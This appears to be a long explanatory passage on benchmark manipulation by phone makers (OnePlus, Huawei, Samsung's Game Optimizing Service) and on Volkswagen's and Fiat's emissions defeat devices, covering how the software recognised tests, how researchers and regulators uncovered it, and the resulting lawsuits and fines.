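Shimpi and Klug expected phone makers to switch from detecting benchmarks by app name to using signs that are harder to disguise, such as a benchmark's code or behaviour. The best-known cases of the next seven years still relied on names. In early 2017, the site XDA Developers reported that the OnePlus 3T looked for benchmark apps by name and kept its processor speeds high while they ran. Primate Labs, which develops Geekbench, supplied a disguised copy of the benchmark, and the phone ran it like any other app. OnePlus promised to stop, but XDA Developers found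 the practice again that June in review units of the OnePlus 5.

In September 2018, AnandTech reported that several phones from Huawei and its Honor brand let graphics benchmarks draw much more power than games could. This raised scores by far more than the few percent typical in 2013. Huawei replied that its competitors did the same and promised to give users access to the high-performance mode.

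In April 2020, AnandTech reported that phones from several makers contained lists of benchmark apps in the software that controlled their MediaTek chips. MediaTek defended this as normal practice in the industry. In 2013, the phone makers had seemed to act on their own, but this time MediaTek had provided the mechanism.

### Slowing everything else

A maker can also run benchmarks at full speed and slow other apps. Samsung's Game Optimizing Service (GOS) slowed the company's phones during games to control heat and save battery power. It became a scandal in early 2022, when the Galaxy S22 went on sale and Samsung blocked the workarounds players had used.

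Ordinary heat management slows a phone as it warms up, but for certain games GOS imposed a fixed limit as soon as the game started, whatever the temperature. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *FTC hits Samsung with 20.1 billion won fine over hidden Galaxy*, GOS cut a Galaxy S22's top processor speed from 2.99 GHz to 0.94 GHz in the shooting game PUBG: New State. OhmyNews' *공정위, 4년만 '갤럭시' 과징금 201억... 삼성 "법적 대응" 반발* adds that the graphics limit fell from 818 MHz to 220 MHz. Samsung had set fixed limits for 82 games on the S21 series, 47 on the S22 series and eight on the Galaxy Tab S8 tablets.

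Tamindir's *Samsung, Galaxy Telefonları Oyunlarda Yavaşlattığı İçin 760 Milyon TL Ceza Aldı* (2026) reports user complaints that GOS slowed thousands of apps based on their identity. This claim is much broader than the regulator's count of games with fixed limits. GOS left the major benchmark apps at full speed.

Slowing other apps can produce the same gap between benchmark and everyday performance as boosting the benchmark. If a maker boosts a 1,000-point phone to 1,100 in the benchmark, the gap is 10%. If it instead leaves the benchmark at 1,000 and holds the same work in other apps to 909, the gap is again 10% (1,000 ÷ 909 = 1.10). A buyer who uses the score to predict how games will run makes the same error in both cases. The phone's owner does notice a difference, because slowing the games makes them worse to play, makes the battery last longer, or both.

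A tester can detect either method by renaming a benchmark, but each requires a different kind of name. If the phone speeds up benchmarks it recognizes, the benchmark runs slower under an unfamiliar name. If the phone instead slows down a list of games, a benchmark with an unfamiliar name still runs at full speed, so the tester has to give it the name of a listed game and see whether it slows down.

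AnandTech described the S4 as raising its graphics chip's speed limit for benchmarks, while Samsung said the phone lowered the limit for games. The same measurements are consistent with both accounts.

The cut to 0.94 GHz alone is a poor measure of how much worse GOS made games run, because a phone has no fan, and a chip that starts at full speed may soon overheat and slow down anyway. 서 reports in *소비자 1690명도 소송 접었는데…삼성 GOS 과징금에 '난감'* that Samsung gave the Korean regulator controlled tests in which, with the limit on, some games ran at a higher average frame rate and the phone stayed cooler. These were Samsung's own tests and covered only some games. The regulator cited complaints of stuttering and reduced resolution, while Samsung's lawyers objected that the regulator's announcement gave no frame-rate figures.

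### Removal from the rankings

Futuremark was the first benchmark company to act against phone makers. On 25 November 2013, it removed several devices' scores from the 3DMark rankings and listed those devices at the bottom. Legit Reviews' *Futuremark Delists Android Mobile Devices For Suspicious 3DMark Scores* identified them as the HTC One, HTC One mini, Galaxy Note 3 and Galaxy Note 10.1 (2014). Futuremark's *3DMark delists Android devices with suspicious scores* (2013) explained that a device must run its benchmarks unmodified, "as if they were any other application". Owners of the delisted devices could still run 3DMark.

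Geekbench's developers looked for boosting more systematically, by adding a detector to the app that included a report with every uploaded result. They analysed thousands of these reports and, in March 2014, named five Samsung and five Sony devices that boosted Geekbench, and excluded those devices' results under Android 4.3 from its chart. Earlier versions of Android on these devices had not boosted Geekbench, so the boost had reached existing owners through a software update, a change that a reviewer who tests a phone at launch would miss. *Futuremark Begins Delisting "Cheating" Mobile Devices from 3DMark Database* (Shimpi, 2013) had already noted that the lists of favoured benchmarks seemed to grow with updates.

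Samsung dropped the boost in its Android 4.4 update. On 24 March 2014, Futuremark (2014) restored the Galaxy S4 and Note 3 running Android 4.4 to its rankings, but still excluded both models running Android 4.3. It said its actions had "paid off". They may well have helped, but Samsung was also facing bad press and, since February, a lawsuit in the United States.

Futuremark later excluded Huawei's Ascend P7, a 2014 phone that had gained up to 28% on popular benchmarks, according to the slides *Huawei Ascend P7 Disqualified by FutureMark for Cheating 3DMark Benchmark Tests*. UL, which had bought Futuremark, removed several Huawei and Honor models in 2018. On 4 March 2022, Geekbench removed Samsung's Galaxy S10, S20, S21 and S22 series because GOS selectively slowed other apps. Geekbench treated this as benchmark manipulation, although GOS had not raised any Geekbench score.

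### The Galaxy S4 class action

Daniel Norcia, a buyer in California, sued Samsung over the Galaxy S4 in February 2014. Samsung tried to force the dispute into arbitration and lost, including on appeal. The court's rulings left only part of one of his four claims, that Samsung had acted unfairly by not disclosing the manipulation. In September 2019, Samsung agreed to pay $2.8 million, according to Law360's *Norcia v. Samsung Telecommunications America, LLC et al*. No court decided whether it had broken the law.

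Press reports often gave a much higher figure. Android Authority's *Samsung will pay Galaxy S4 owners $10 for benchmark cheating* (2019), for example, put the settlement at $13.4 million, including $10.6 million for an injunction (a court order on Samsung's future conduct). The judge rejected the injunction's valuation when he approved the settlement on 20 July 2021, because the plaintiff's expert had estimated what Samsung gained from the manipulation instead of what the injunction was worth to buyers (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order re Final Approval, Attorneys' Fees and Costs, and Incentive Award*, 2021).

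The settlement covered about 367,000 people who had bought a 16 GB Galaxy S4 in California between April and July 2013. Each could claim up to $10, half the approximate cost of the phone's processor. Only 7,468 people, about 2%, did. Even if every claim was valid, buyers received less than $75,000, or under 3% of the fund. Their lawyers received $840,000 in fees and Norcia received $3,000. The remainder after costs, roughly $1.6 million by these figures, was to go to a technology law clinic at the University of California, Berkeley.

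For three years, the injunction required Samsung's American business to obtain confirmation that its new phones did not contain software that "detects and boosts" benchmark scores. That wording fits the Galaxy S4 well but GOS poorly, because a phone can slow a list of games without detecting a benchmark or boosting anything.

### Korea's fine over the Game Optimizing Service

Samsung apologised to its customers in March 2022 and issued an update that removed the fixed limits. South Korea's Fair Trade Commission did not announce a penalty until 27 October 2026, when it provisionally fined Samsung 20.114 billion won, about $15.2 million, and ordered it to stop similar advertising. OhmyNews reports that the commission set the fine at 0.5% of about 4 trillion won in sales. The commission's examiner had proposed up to 64.4 billion won, but the commission gave Samsung credit for correcting the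 problem itself. Samsung plans to challenge the decision in court.

The commission found that Samsung had deceived buyers by advertising the S21, S22 and Tab S8 for demanding games without disclosing the limits. Press accounts of the decision do not mention any finding about benchmark scores. The commission therefore punished Samsung for concealing the slowdown, and the case sets no precedent for punishing inflated scores.

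Korean courts had reached mixed conclusions about the same conduct. In June 2025, a district court found the advertising deceptive but dismissed the buyers' claims because they had not proved a loss. The Seoul High Court then proposed a settlement, which became final in March 2026 when nobody objected. According to The Korea Times' *FTC's Samsung penalty revives questions over regulatory consistency* (2026), the High Court found it difficult to classify the advertising as deceptive. Holod's *Samsung умышленно замедлял смартфоны* (2026) reported that the settlement required Samsung to pay each claimant an undisclosed sum. Korean accounts stress that no court held the company liable for damages, which is compatible with Holod's report because a settlement can include a payment without a finding of liability.

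### Why the practice kept coming back

Many competing phones used the same chips, so a few percent could decide which one came first in a comparison. To get that advantage, a maker only had to keep a list of app names and update it occasionally. A maker that stopped alone would fall behind its rivals, as the Nexus 4 had. When all the leading phones favoured the same benchmark, as they did with Vellamo, the advantage largely cancelled out, but each maker still had a reason not to be the first to stop.

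Shimpi and Klug thought the bad publicity should have outweighed such small gains. Despite their July article, Samsung made the Note 3 run faster for even more benchmarks that autumn, though the two acknowledged that two months might have been too short for a change. Most buyers probably never heard about the problem. Kishonti, like Futuremark, relied on fees from the companies whose products it tested.

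The penalties were late or easy to reverse. A maker could return to the 3DMark rankings with a software update, and by then many buyers had already chosen a phone. In the Galaxy S4 case, the plaintiff's expert estimated that Samsung gained about $10.6 million from the manipulation. The judge doubted the expert's data and methods, but if the estimate was roughly right, Samsung gained almost four times what it paid into the settlement fund eight years later.

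## How Volkswagen's engine software recognised an emissions test

Volkswagen's software had to infer from the car's sensors whether the driver was following an official test cycle, because it had no direct identifier to check. A phone, by comparison, can recognise a benchmark by the app's name.

The software ran on the engine control unit, a computer that repeatedly reads sensors for speed, temperature and pedal position and adjusts the fuel injectors and valves accordingly. All the cars in the Volkswagen scandal used the EDC17, made by the German supplier Bosch. Contag and colleagues reconstructed the logic of its software from the finished program.

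Contag and colleagues also had some of Bosch's own documentation. Bosch describes each version of the software in a function sheet, a set of block diagrams with explanatory text. One function sheet runs to 8,771 pages. These documents are not public, but car enthusiasts who modify their engines trade them online. Some of the firmware (the software stored in the control unit) also came from the enthusiasts' forums, and according to UC San Diego's *Researchers find computer code that Volkswagen used to cheat emissions tests* (2017), the rest came from Volkswagen's maintenance website. The researchers could not be certain that the traded documents were authentic, but they confirmed that the recognition logic in the function sheets matched the code in the firmware.

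Felix Domke, a member of the team, had already found the same logic in his own Volkswagen Sharan. The control unit's chip was protected to prevent anyone from reading the stored program. In the conference talk *Software Defined Emissions*, Domke described how he lowered the chip's supply voltage until the protection failed on about one start in ten. He then drove the car through the test cycle while recording its data, and confirmed that the logic worked as the code suggested.

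### The acoustic condition

In its function sheets, Bosch calls the recognition logic the "customer-specific acoustic condition"; the customer is Volkswagen. The name suggests noise control, and fuel injection timing does affect a diesel engine's knocking sound, but researchers at UC San Diego consider the name a euphemism.

Volkswagen's engineers took the idea from Audi, the company's subsidiary. In May 2006, one of them warned colleagues by email that Audi's function was "pure" cycle-beating, meaning it existed to detect and defeat emissions tests. The engineer wrote that they absolutely could not use it in that form for the planned American diesel. Volkswagen admitted this in its 2017 plea agreement with the US Department of Justice.

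The acoustic condition produces a single value that other parts of the software can read, 1 for test mode and 0 for road mode. Contag and colleagues reconstructed the steps:

1. While the engine is starting, the software checks the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil, and the air pressure. In one version, each temperature has to be between −50 and 140°C and the pressure at least 795 hectopascals. If all four values are in range, the car enters test mode. If any is out of range, the car starts in road mode.
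2. During the trip, the software cancels test mode once a set time has passed since the driver first pressed the accelerator beyond a set point, or once the engine has completed a set number of revolutions.
3. In versions from about May 2007 onwards, the software also compares the distance driven with stored curves for official test cycles. It cancels test mode once the trip has departed from all of them.

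Any one of these conditions cancels test mode. The check in step 1 applies only while the engine is starting, so test mode cannot return until the next start.

The limits in step 1 exclude very few trips. An air pressure of 795 hectopascals is normal at an altitude of about 2,000 metres, so a car that started high in the mountains might begin in road mode, but nearly every other car would begin in test mode. The software therefore relied mainly on the later steps to tell a test from an ordinary trip.

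### The time and distance curves

An official test cycle specifies the car's speed at each moment, which also determines how far the car should have travelled by then. For each cycle, the software stored two curves giving the greatest and smallest distances it would accept at each moment. It began the comparison once the car had exceeded a set speed, such as 9.5 km/h. As long as the distance driven stayed between the two curves, the software treated the trip as one that might be that test.

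Distance is practical to compare because a human driver never follows the speed schedule exactly, but driving slightly too fast for a few seconds and then slightly too slowly hardly changes the total distance.

The US city cycle, FTP-75, covers 17.77 km in 1,877 seconds, an average of about 34 km/h. In the firmware of one Volkswagen Passat, the curves for FTP-75 stayed within 4.2 km of the cycle. A car on a motorway at a steady 110 km/h would be more than 4.2 km ahead of a car driving at the test's average speed after a little more than three minutes. After ten minutes, the motorway car would have covered 18.3 km, more than the whole test, and the other car 5.7 km.

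A car can also leave the curves by going too slowly. If it crawls through traffic at 5 km/h for ten minutes, it covers only 0.8 km and falls 4.9 km behind.

Contag and colleagues call each pair of curves a profile. The software tracks each profile separately and cancels test mode only when the trip has left every profile at least once, so leaving the FTP-75 curves is not enough to put the car in road mode. The same Passat also had a profile for the US highway cycle, with curves that strayed from the cycle by as much as 16.1 km. The motorway trip might have stayed within those curves for longer than it stayed within the FTP-75 curves.

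Suppose a car has only two profiles, A and B, and a trip leaves the curves of A in the fourth minute and those of B in the twelfth. The car therefore runs in test mode for twelve minutes and in road mode from then on. Returning to the curves of A in the eighth minute makes no difference, because the software has already recorded the departure.

Volkswagen could adjust the curves without changing the program. It could disable a profile by setting the upper curve to zero and the lower one to the highest possible value, so that no trip would fit. Some profiles ended shortly before the official cycle, so a car would leave test mode while the test was still running. Contag and colleagues thought the measurement would most likely miss a change so close to the end.

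### From five profiles to ten

The number of profiles and the number of engine functions that used the result both grew over the years. The entries up to 2009 come from function sheets for different models of the control unit, and the last entry comes from firmware.

| Date | Profiles | What used the acoustic condition |
|---|---|---|
| June 2005 | 0 | Fuel injection and fuel pressure |
| May 2007 | 5 | Fuel injection |
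| February 2008 | 5 | Fuel injection, air supply and particulate filter |
| May 2008 | 5 | The same functions and the urea system |
| January 2009 | 7 | Nine functions, including fuel injection, air supply and smoke limiting |
| December 2014 | 10, three of them with a steering check | At least the air supply, in many versions |

The three newest profiles were much looser than most of the older ones. One of them accepted ten different test cycles from Europe, Japan and the United States. A looser profile is less likely to miss a test, but it also fits more ordinary trips. Domke thought someone's morning commute could match one by accident, in which case the car would run in test mode every morning.

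The steering check applied only to these three profiles. The software ruled out all three if the driver turned the steering wheel more than 20 degrees from the centre and kept it there for over a second, which would happen on almost any commute.

Contag and colleagues say the number of profiles rose from seven to ten in 2009. But when they scanned their firmware collection for the steering check, they found it in only four versions, all for the Passat and all apparently released on 3 December 2014. The check therefore probably dates from 2014, when California's regulator was already investigating Volkswagen's emissions.

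Volkswagen distributed the new software in a recall. In its instructions to workshops, which Domke obtained, the company described the software as an improvement that would optimise the car's emissions. The Truth About Cars' *Indictment* (2016) reports American prosecutors' claim that Volkswagen told customers the update would fix the cause of warranty claims, when its actual purposes included recognising tests better and reducing stress on the emission controls.

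### Why mistakes in one direction were cheap

The software had to detect every test, even if that meant classifying some ordinary trips as tests. A manufacturer cannot sell a model in the United States without a certificate from the EPA, so a single failed test could keep the model off the market.

At nearly every step, Volkswagen's software avoided the more serious error, which was mistaking an emissions test for ordinary driving. It started almost every trip in test mode, and a trip had to depart from all the profiles, including the loose ones, before this check could turn test mode off. Even if one ordinary trip in ten had matched a profile to the end, the software would still have saved fuel and reduced wear on the filter on most of the other nine.

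The software turned on full emission controls during a test, but the controls could also run fully at the beginning of an ordinary trip, and for as long as the trip resembled a test. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* states that they came on fully only during the test, which is a fair summary of the software's purpose.

Mistaking one ordinary trip for a test did little harm, but the effects of many such mistakes could add up. Domke suspects that some American cars spent so much time in test mode that their particulate filters clogged. He calls this partly speculation, though it fits the prosecutors' account of warranty claims and stress on the emission controls. It would also explain the steering check, which reduced the number of ordinary trips in test mode without making the software more likely to miss a test on a dynamometer. The seven older profiles probably did not need the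 check because few ordinary trips would match their tighter curves for long.

### What changed in road mode

The control unit held two sets of values for some of its calculations, and the acoustic condition determined which set it used. One of these calculations corrected the quantity of fuel in the pilot injections, the small injections that come before the main one. The correction was a fixed amount in test mode but depended on engine speed in road mode. The timing and quantity of injected fuel affect the engine's power and its exhaust.

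The acoustic condition also changed how much exhaust the engine took back in. The software calculated how much fresh air the engine should receive, and used that to calculate how much exhaust to recirculate. The acoustic condition could reduce recirculation on the road by selecting a different value for the air. This increased NOx but produced less soot.

There is less technical detail about urea. Contag and colleagues found the acoustic condition in the urea system's entry in two function sheets from 2008. They mention reports that several Volkswagen models limited urea outside the test, but they did not analyse that code. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, Volkswagen told regulators that three generations of its cars, including those that used urea, had a second set of values meant for use only during certification tests.

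Road mode reduced wear on Volkswagen's short-lived particulate filter, and cars with urea injection needed fewer refills or could carry a smaller tank. Domke estimated that adding a urea system cost roughly $500 per car, which is a lot for a small car. Makers therefore also had reason to get by with exhaust recirculation, the cheapest method, even though heavy use of it makes a car less pleasant to drive.

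Volkswagen's supervisors also had a commercial reason. They wanted to sell many diesel cars in the United States, where a stricter NOx limit would take effect in 2007. According to the plea agreement with the Department of Justice, they realised that they could not design an engine that would both meet the limit and attract enough buyers. The software let them sell an engine that met the limit only during the test and sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted NOx on the road.

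### The Fiat 500X timer

Contag and colleagues also examined the Fiat 500X, a small SUV whose diesel engine used the same family of Bosch control units. Its software changed how often it cleaned the car's NOx storage catalyst, depending on how long the engine had been running. They did not find the acoustic condition or the curves used in Volkswagen's software.

Fiat's software had two sets of rules for deciding when to clean the catalyst. The function sheet labels one "homologation", the official approval of a car for sale, and the other "real driving". The homologation rules could start a cleaning only during the first 1,600 seconds (26 minutes and 40 seconds) after the engine started, and only if the car had used no more than 1.3 litres of fuel. They allowed one cleaning every five minutes, or about five in that time. After 1,600 seconds, only the real-driving rules could start a cleaning,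 and the car cleaned the catalyst less often, which saved fuel but let more NOx escape.

The timer works because official tests are short. It needs only a clock and a fuel counter, with no information about a particular test cycle. But it gives the maker less of an advantage than Volkswagen's curves, because the car stays in its cleaner mode for every trip of less than 26 minutes. A Volkswagen could switch to road mode within minutes if the trip resembled none of the stored cycles.

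In February 2016, Fiat Chrysler stated that its diesel cars had no mechanism to detect a laboratory test or to operate emission controls only during one. A timer is arguably compatible with both claims, since it does not detect a laboratory and runs on every trip. The labels in the function sheet are harder to reconcile with the denial, because they show that someone wrote one set of rules for official approval and another for the road. Fiat Chrysler had not acknowledged a defeat device by the time Contag and colleagues published their analysis, and whether a timer legally counts as one is a separate question.

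### Searching hundreds of firmware versions

To see how widely Volkswagen had used the curves, Contag and colleagues wrote CurveDiff, a program that searches firmware for them. It analyses the code without running it, because the team had no easy way to simulate a control unit.

Bosch's software contains a general function that reads a value from a stored curve, and many unrelated parts of the engine program use it. CurveDiff looks for places where the program uses this function to read two different curves with the same input, the time, and then checks whether another value, the distance, lies between the two results.

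When CurveDiff finds such a pair, it extracts the curves, converts the speeds in published test cycles to distances, and compares the cycles with the curves. A cycle counts as a match if it stays between the curves for the first 90% of its length. The team ignored the last 10% because some profiles end early. They looked for curves partly because a manufacturer would struggle to deny the purpose of software that contains the official test cycles.

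According to the paper's results section, the team tried to analyse 963 firmware versions, of which 20 took too long and 19 failed, leaving 924. The introduction gives the total as 926. CurveDiff found a potential defeat device in 406 of the 924 versions (44%). In 73 of those, every profile was disabled, so 333 versions (36%) had at least one active profile. The analysis took less than two minutes per version on average, at least a hundred times faster than testing a car on a dynamometer.

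An active profile shows that the software could recognise a test, but not that anything changed as a result. CurveDiff also checked whether the acoustic condition affected exhaust recirculation. It found a possible connection in at least 268 versions and confirmed in 247 that the condition selected different values. These 247 are the best-supported cases because they contain both the test recognition and the switch. In the others, the acoustic condition may have changed something that CurveDiff did not check.

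Firmware versions from October 2016, more than a year after the EPA accused Volkswagen, still contain active profiles. The profiles alone don't show whether those cars still cheated in this way, because the company may have left the recognition code in place and made the values for test and road mode the same.

The 44% is a share of software versions, not of cars, and the number of cars running each version may have ranged from very few to many thousands. The team did not draw a random sample but used the versions it could get, mostly from Volkswagen's website. It identified the car models from spare-parts sellers' databases, whose accuracy the sellers do not guarantee.

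CurveDiff can miss defeat devices. It examines each function of the program separately, so it might overlook a comparison that is spread over several. It would not have found Fiat's timer, and it could also miss software that recognises a test from the pattern of engine torque or from the temperature and air pressure in the laboratory. The team could not identify a matching test cycle for some of the profiles CurveDiff found.

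### Who wrote the code and who set the values

A carmaker buys the control unit from Bosch with the software already on it, then adapts it to each model by setting thousands of values, such as temperature limits and the points that define a curve. Contag and colleagues found no evidence that carmakers wrote any of the code. All the code they analysed appeared in documents that carried Bosch's copyright and named the carmaker as the customer. They concluded there was strong evidence that Bosch created both defeat devices and that Volkswagen and Fiat enabled them.

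The code's effect depended on the values. If every profile was disabled, the curves could never keep a car in test mode, and if both modes had identical values, the acoustic condition would change nothing. A switch in the Fiat's settings could also turn off its separate homologation rules. Bosch could therefore supply the same program to carmakers whether or not they used the function.

A third company, the Berlin engineering firm IAV, complicates this division. Volkswagen owned half of IAV and was its largest customer. In its plea agreement with the Department of Justice, IAV admitted that one of its employees, at Volkswagen's request, had documented a change to the acoustic function on 10 November 2006. It also admitted that this function became the defeat device. Engineers from IAV and Volkswagen later travelled to the United States to check on test drives that the device worked. Function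 sheets with curves appear about six months after the documented change, so the change may well have been the addition of the curves.

Bosch's copyright on the function sheets is therefore good evidence that Bosch supplied the code, but weaker evidence that it designed the function. According to the plea agreements, Volkswagen requested the function and decided to use it. In November 2006, after engineers had objected, a Volkswagen supervisor approved production with the defeat device and told those present, in substance, not to get caught.

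## How Volkswagen was found out and punished

Official testing did not reveal the software for about seven years after the first of these cars went on sale in the United States. Manufacturers had to retest customers' cars that had covered at least 50,000 miles, and the EPA checked a few dozen more cars a year in its own laboratory. Both ran these tests on dynamometers, where the software could recognise them. US rules required road measurements for heavy trucks but not for cars.

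### The West Virginia University study

The discovery began with road tests in Europe, where researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found that diesel cars' NOx emissions averaged four to seven times the legal limit. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, then decided to have similar tests done on diesels sold in the United States.

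SBS's *VW's 'clean diesel' strategy unraveled by outside emissions tests* reports that the ICCT expected the American cars to be cleaner because they had to meet stricter limits, and was not looking for fraud. Splinter's *How a fluke got Volkswagen caught* adds that the ICCT hoped to prove to Europeans that cars could also pass on the road if the rules were strict enough.

West Virginia University got the job. Its team, Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), had proposed a budget of about $194,000 but received about $69,000. One member, Thiruvengadam (2019), later wrote that serendipity had played a major role.

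*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) called the cars Vehicles A, B and C. The press later identified them as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. The Jetta had a NOx storage catalyst, and the other two used urea. The team rented the Jetta and the BMW and got the Passat from a private owner, so no manufacturer could prepare a car for the test.

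The researchers fitted each car with a portable emissions measurement system, which measures the concentration of NOx in the exhaust and how fast the exhaust flows. Multiplying the two gives the mass of NOx emitted each second, and dividing the total mass by the distance driven gives grams per kilometre.

The team used five routes in California. One was a 70-kilometre motorway drive, and another climbed about 1,000 metres into the hills near Los Angeles. The other three were city routes in Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. The Los Angeles one largely followed the streets on which engineers had originally based the official city test cycle. The team also drove the Passat nearly 4,000 kilometres from Los Angeles to Seattle and back.

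The limit for all three cars was 0.043 grams of NOx per kilometre. The table gives the average results as multiples of that limit, calculated from Thompson and colleagues' figures. A dash means the car did not do that test.

| Test | Jetta | Passat | BMW X5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, Los Angeles | 14 | 8 | 1.1 |
| City, Los Angeles | 23 | 19 | 1.6 |
| Hills near Los Angeles | 35 | 16 | 9.5 |
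| City, San Diego | 34 | 16 | – |
| City, San Francisco | – | 19 | 1.2 |
| Official city cycle, in the laboratory | 0.5 | 0.4 | – |

The state's regulator, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), produced the laboratory results by testing the two Volkswagens on its own dynamometer. The Jetta emitted 22 milligrams per kilometre there and 989 on the streets of Los Angeles, which was 23 times the limit and 45 times its laboratory result.

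Innocent explanations were hard to find. The team had scanned all three cars for faults and found none. The road tests began with warm engines, which should have made the cars cleaner than in the laboratory, where the cycle includes a cold start. The equipment and two occupants made the Jetta 9% heavier than the weight assumed in the laboratory test, far too little to explain such a large difference in emissions.

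The BMW served in effect as a control. It carried even more equipment than the Volkswagens and stayed close to the limit on three of its four routes, which showed that strict limits were compatible with ordinary driving. The control was imperfect because the BMW's NOx rose to almost ten times the limit in the hills, and its Los Angeles city run took place on a public holiday, when traffic moved at 38 km/h instead of the 24 km/h that the Volkswagens had averaged.

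Thompson and colleagues gave the Jetta's highest result as 35 times the limit, but Volkswagen's plea agreement gives a figure of approximately 40. Both fit the data, because the 35 is an average of two drives in the hills. The Jetta's worst single drive was in San Diego, where it emitted 1.72 grams per kilometre, 40 times the limit, while burning soot out of its particulate filter.

The report suggested several technical reasons for the Passat's poor results, such as a catalyst that was too small or a urea dose set low to make the tank last longer. Daniel Carder told DW that the emission controls had clearly not been active when needed, but that the team could not tell whether the cause was manipulation or a technical failure. John German of the ICCT immediately suspected a defeat device. He explained in MPR News' *How a little lab in West Virginia caught Volkswagen's big cheat* (2015) that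 you don't accuse a company of such a thing unless you are absolutely sure.

### What Volkswagen told the regulators

The best account of the next 18 months is the Statement of Facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*. Volkswagen agreed that the statement was true, but it names none of the people involved and covers only what the company was willing to admit.

Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014, about two months before the report came out. Engineers formed a task force to answer the regulators' questions. On 28 April, its members briefed a supervisor in quality management on what the company might have to pay, including a fine for each car, if the regulators discovered the defeat device. Supervisors decided to conceal the device while appearing to cooperate.

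CARB, working with the EPA, asked Volkswagen increasingly detailed questions and ran more tests of its own. On 1 October 2014, Volkswagen employees gave CARB several false reasons for the high emissions, including driving patterns and technical problems.

Volkswagen also offered a remedy, the software update it distributed in a recall. The update originated in a problem from 2012, when parts began to fail in customers' cars. The company's engineers suspected, as Domke later would, that the cars were spending too much time in test mode. In July 2012 they explained this to two supervisors using a document that described the software, and each supervisor told them to destroy the document.

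The engineers decided that the cars should start in road mode and switch to test mode only when they detected a test, the reverse of the arrangement that Contag and colleagues found. They also added the steering check. These changes made the defeat device more precise. Some employees objected to expanding it, but a senior supervisor authorised the expansion in April 2013. Volkswagen put the new software into new cars first. Then, around 2014, while CARB was investigating the gap between laboratory and road emissions, it used a recall to install the software in cars that customers already owned. It misled both regulators and customers about the purpose of the update.

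In the spring of 2015, CARB tested updated cars in the laboratory and on the road and found that their NOx emissions were still too high. None of Volkswagen's technical explanations accounted for the results.

The regulators' strongest leverage was their power to withhold the certificate that every new model needs. In January 2015, CARB told Volkswagen that it would not approve the 2016 models with 3.0-litre diesel engines until Audi, which had developed the engine, confirmed that these cars did not have the same problem as the smaller ones. This put pressure on Audi to answer but gave CARB no way to check the answer. Audi employees gave a false assurance on 24 March, and CARB approved the cars the next day.

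### The admission

The regulators also threatened to withhold approval for the 2016 models with the 2.0-litre engine, and this time they persisted. Supervisors in Germany asked for a briefing and received it on 27 July 2015. On 18 August, they approved a script for a meeting with CARB the next day. The script continued the concealment because Volkswagen still hoped to get its new cars approved.

At the meeting, one employee disobeyed the instructions and explained that some cars treated their exhaust differently on a dynamometer than on the road. On 3 September, a supervisor formally admitted to CARB and the EPA that Volkswagen had installed a defeat device, but falsely implied that he had not known about it before. The EPA issued its notice of violation on 18 September. The allegations covered about 482,000 cars in the United States, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA,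 California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Transport & Environment's *VW caught cheating emissions tests by US regulators after ICCT tip-off* reports a worldwide figure of 11 million. Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's chief executive, resigned within days.

During the two weeks between the employee's disclosure and the formal admission, Volkswagen's lawyers were preparing an order to preserve documents. One in-house lawyer in Germany warned engineers that the order was coming and suggested they check their files. Several understood this as advice to delete them. About 40 employees of Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents, and at least two asked their counterparts at IAV to do the same. Volkswagen later recovered many of the files and reported the deletions to prosecutors.

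Volkswagen hid the software in its larger engine for longer. When the EPA accused the company on 2 November 2015 of using forbidden software in its 3.0-litre cars, Volkswagen denied it. Audi admitted to one defeat device on 19 November and to further elements the following summer. The software made these cars use less urea on the road.

The West Virginia study found the gap between laboratory and road emissions, but road measurements alone could not show its cause. People inside Volkswagen explained it after regulators refused to let the company sell new cars. Contag and colleagues reconstructed the code only after that.

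### The penalties

The table lists the main sanctions against Volkswagen, its managers and its suppliers. Audi and Porsche belong to the Volkswagen group.

| Date | Who | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | Volkswagen | US civil settlement over the 2.0-litre cars, up to $14.7 billion |
| January 2017 | Volkswagen | US criminal fine of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion |
| 2017 | Bosch | $327.5 million for US car owners |
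| August 2017 | James Liang, engineer | 40 months in prison in the US |
| December 2017 | Oliver Schmidt, manager | Seven years in prison in the US |
| June 2018 | Volkswagen | German fine of €1 billion |
| October 2018 | Audi | German fine of €800 million |
| December 2018 | IAV | US criminal fine of $35 million |
| May 2019 | Porsche | German fine of €535 million |
| May 2019 | Bosch | German fine of €90 million |
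| June 2023 | Rupert Stadler, former head of Audi | Suspended sentence of 21 months and a payment of €1.1 million |
| May 2025 | Four former Volkswagen managers | Two prison sentences and two suspended sentences, under appeal |

EPA's *Announcements for Volkswagen Violations* gives the $14.7 billion as a maximum, because the cost depended on how many owners took part. The $4.3 billion in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* combines the criminal fine and the civil penalties of January 2017, and brings the total to $19 billion. A separate settlement covered the 3.0-litre cars, and the U.S. total came to more than $20 billion, according to *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess*, a late 2026 report by the news agency dpa-AFX. Common estimates of the worldwide cost exceed €30 billion. They include fines, compensation, repairs and legal fees, but not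 lost sales.

The criminal fine could have been much larger. US sentencing guidelines start with the loss the crime caused and multiply it according to the company's culpability. Prosecutors halved their estimate of the loss to $8.54 billion to allow for the risk of losing in court. Volkswagen's culpability score was 11, which included five points because senior people in a large organisation had taken part, three for obstruction of justice, and a deduction of two for cooperating and accepting responsibility. That score gives a multiplier between two and four, so the guideline range for the fine was $17.1 billion to $34.2 billion.

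The prosecutors took about 20% off the lower end for cooperation, which left roughly $13.7 billion. They then credited Volkswagen with the $11 billion it had already agreed to spend on car owners and reducing NOx pollution. The remainder is close to the $2.8 billion the company paid. The fine looks small beside the civil settlement partly because the prosecutors counted most of that settlement towards it.

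Volkswagen also accepted three years' probation and an independent monitor, who had to report any defeat device still in use. By the time of the plea, the company had dismissed six people and suspended eight.

IAV received a lighter punishment. In its *Plea Agreement* with the company, the U.S. Department of Justice acknowledged that IAV had played a minor role and reduced the fine to $35 million because a larger one could have threatened the firm's survival.

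### The managers in court

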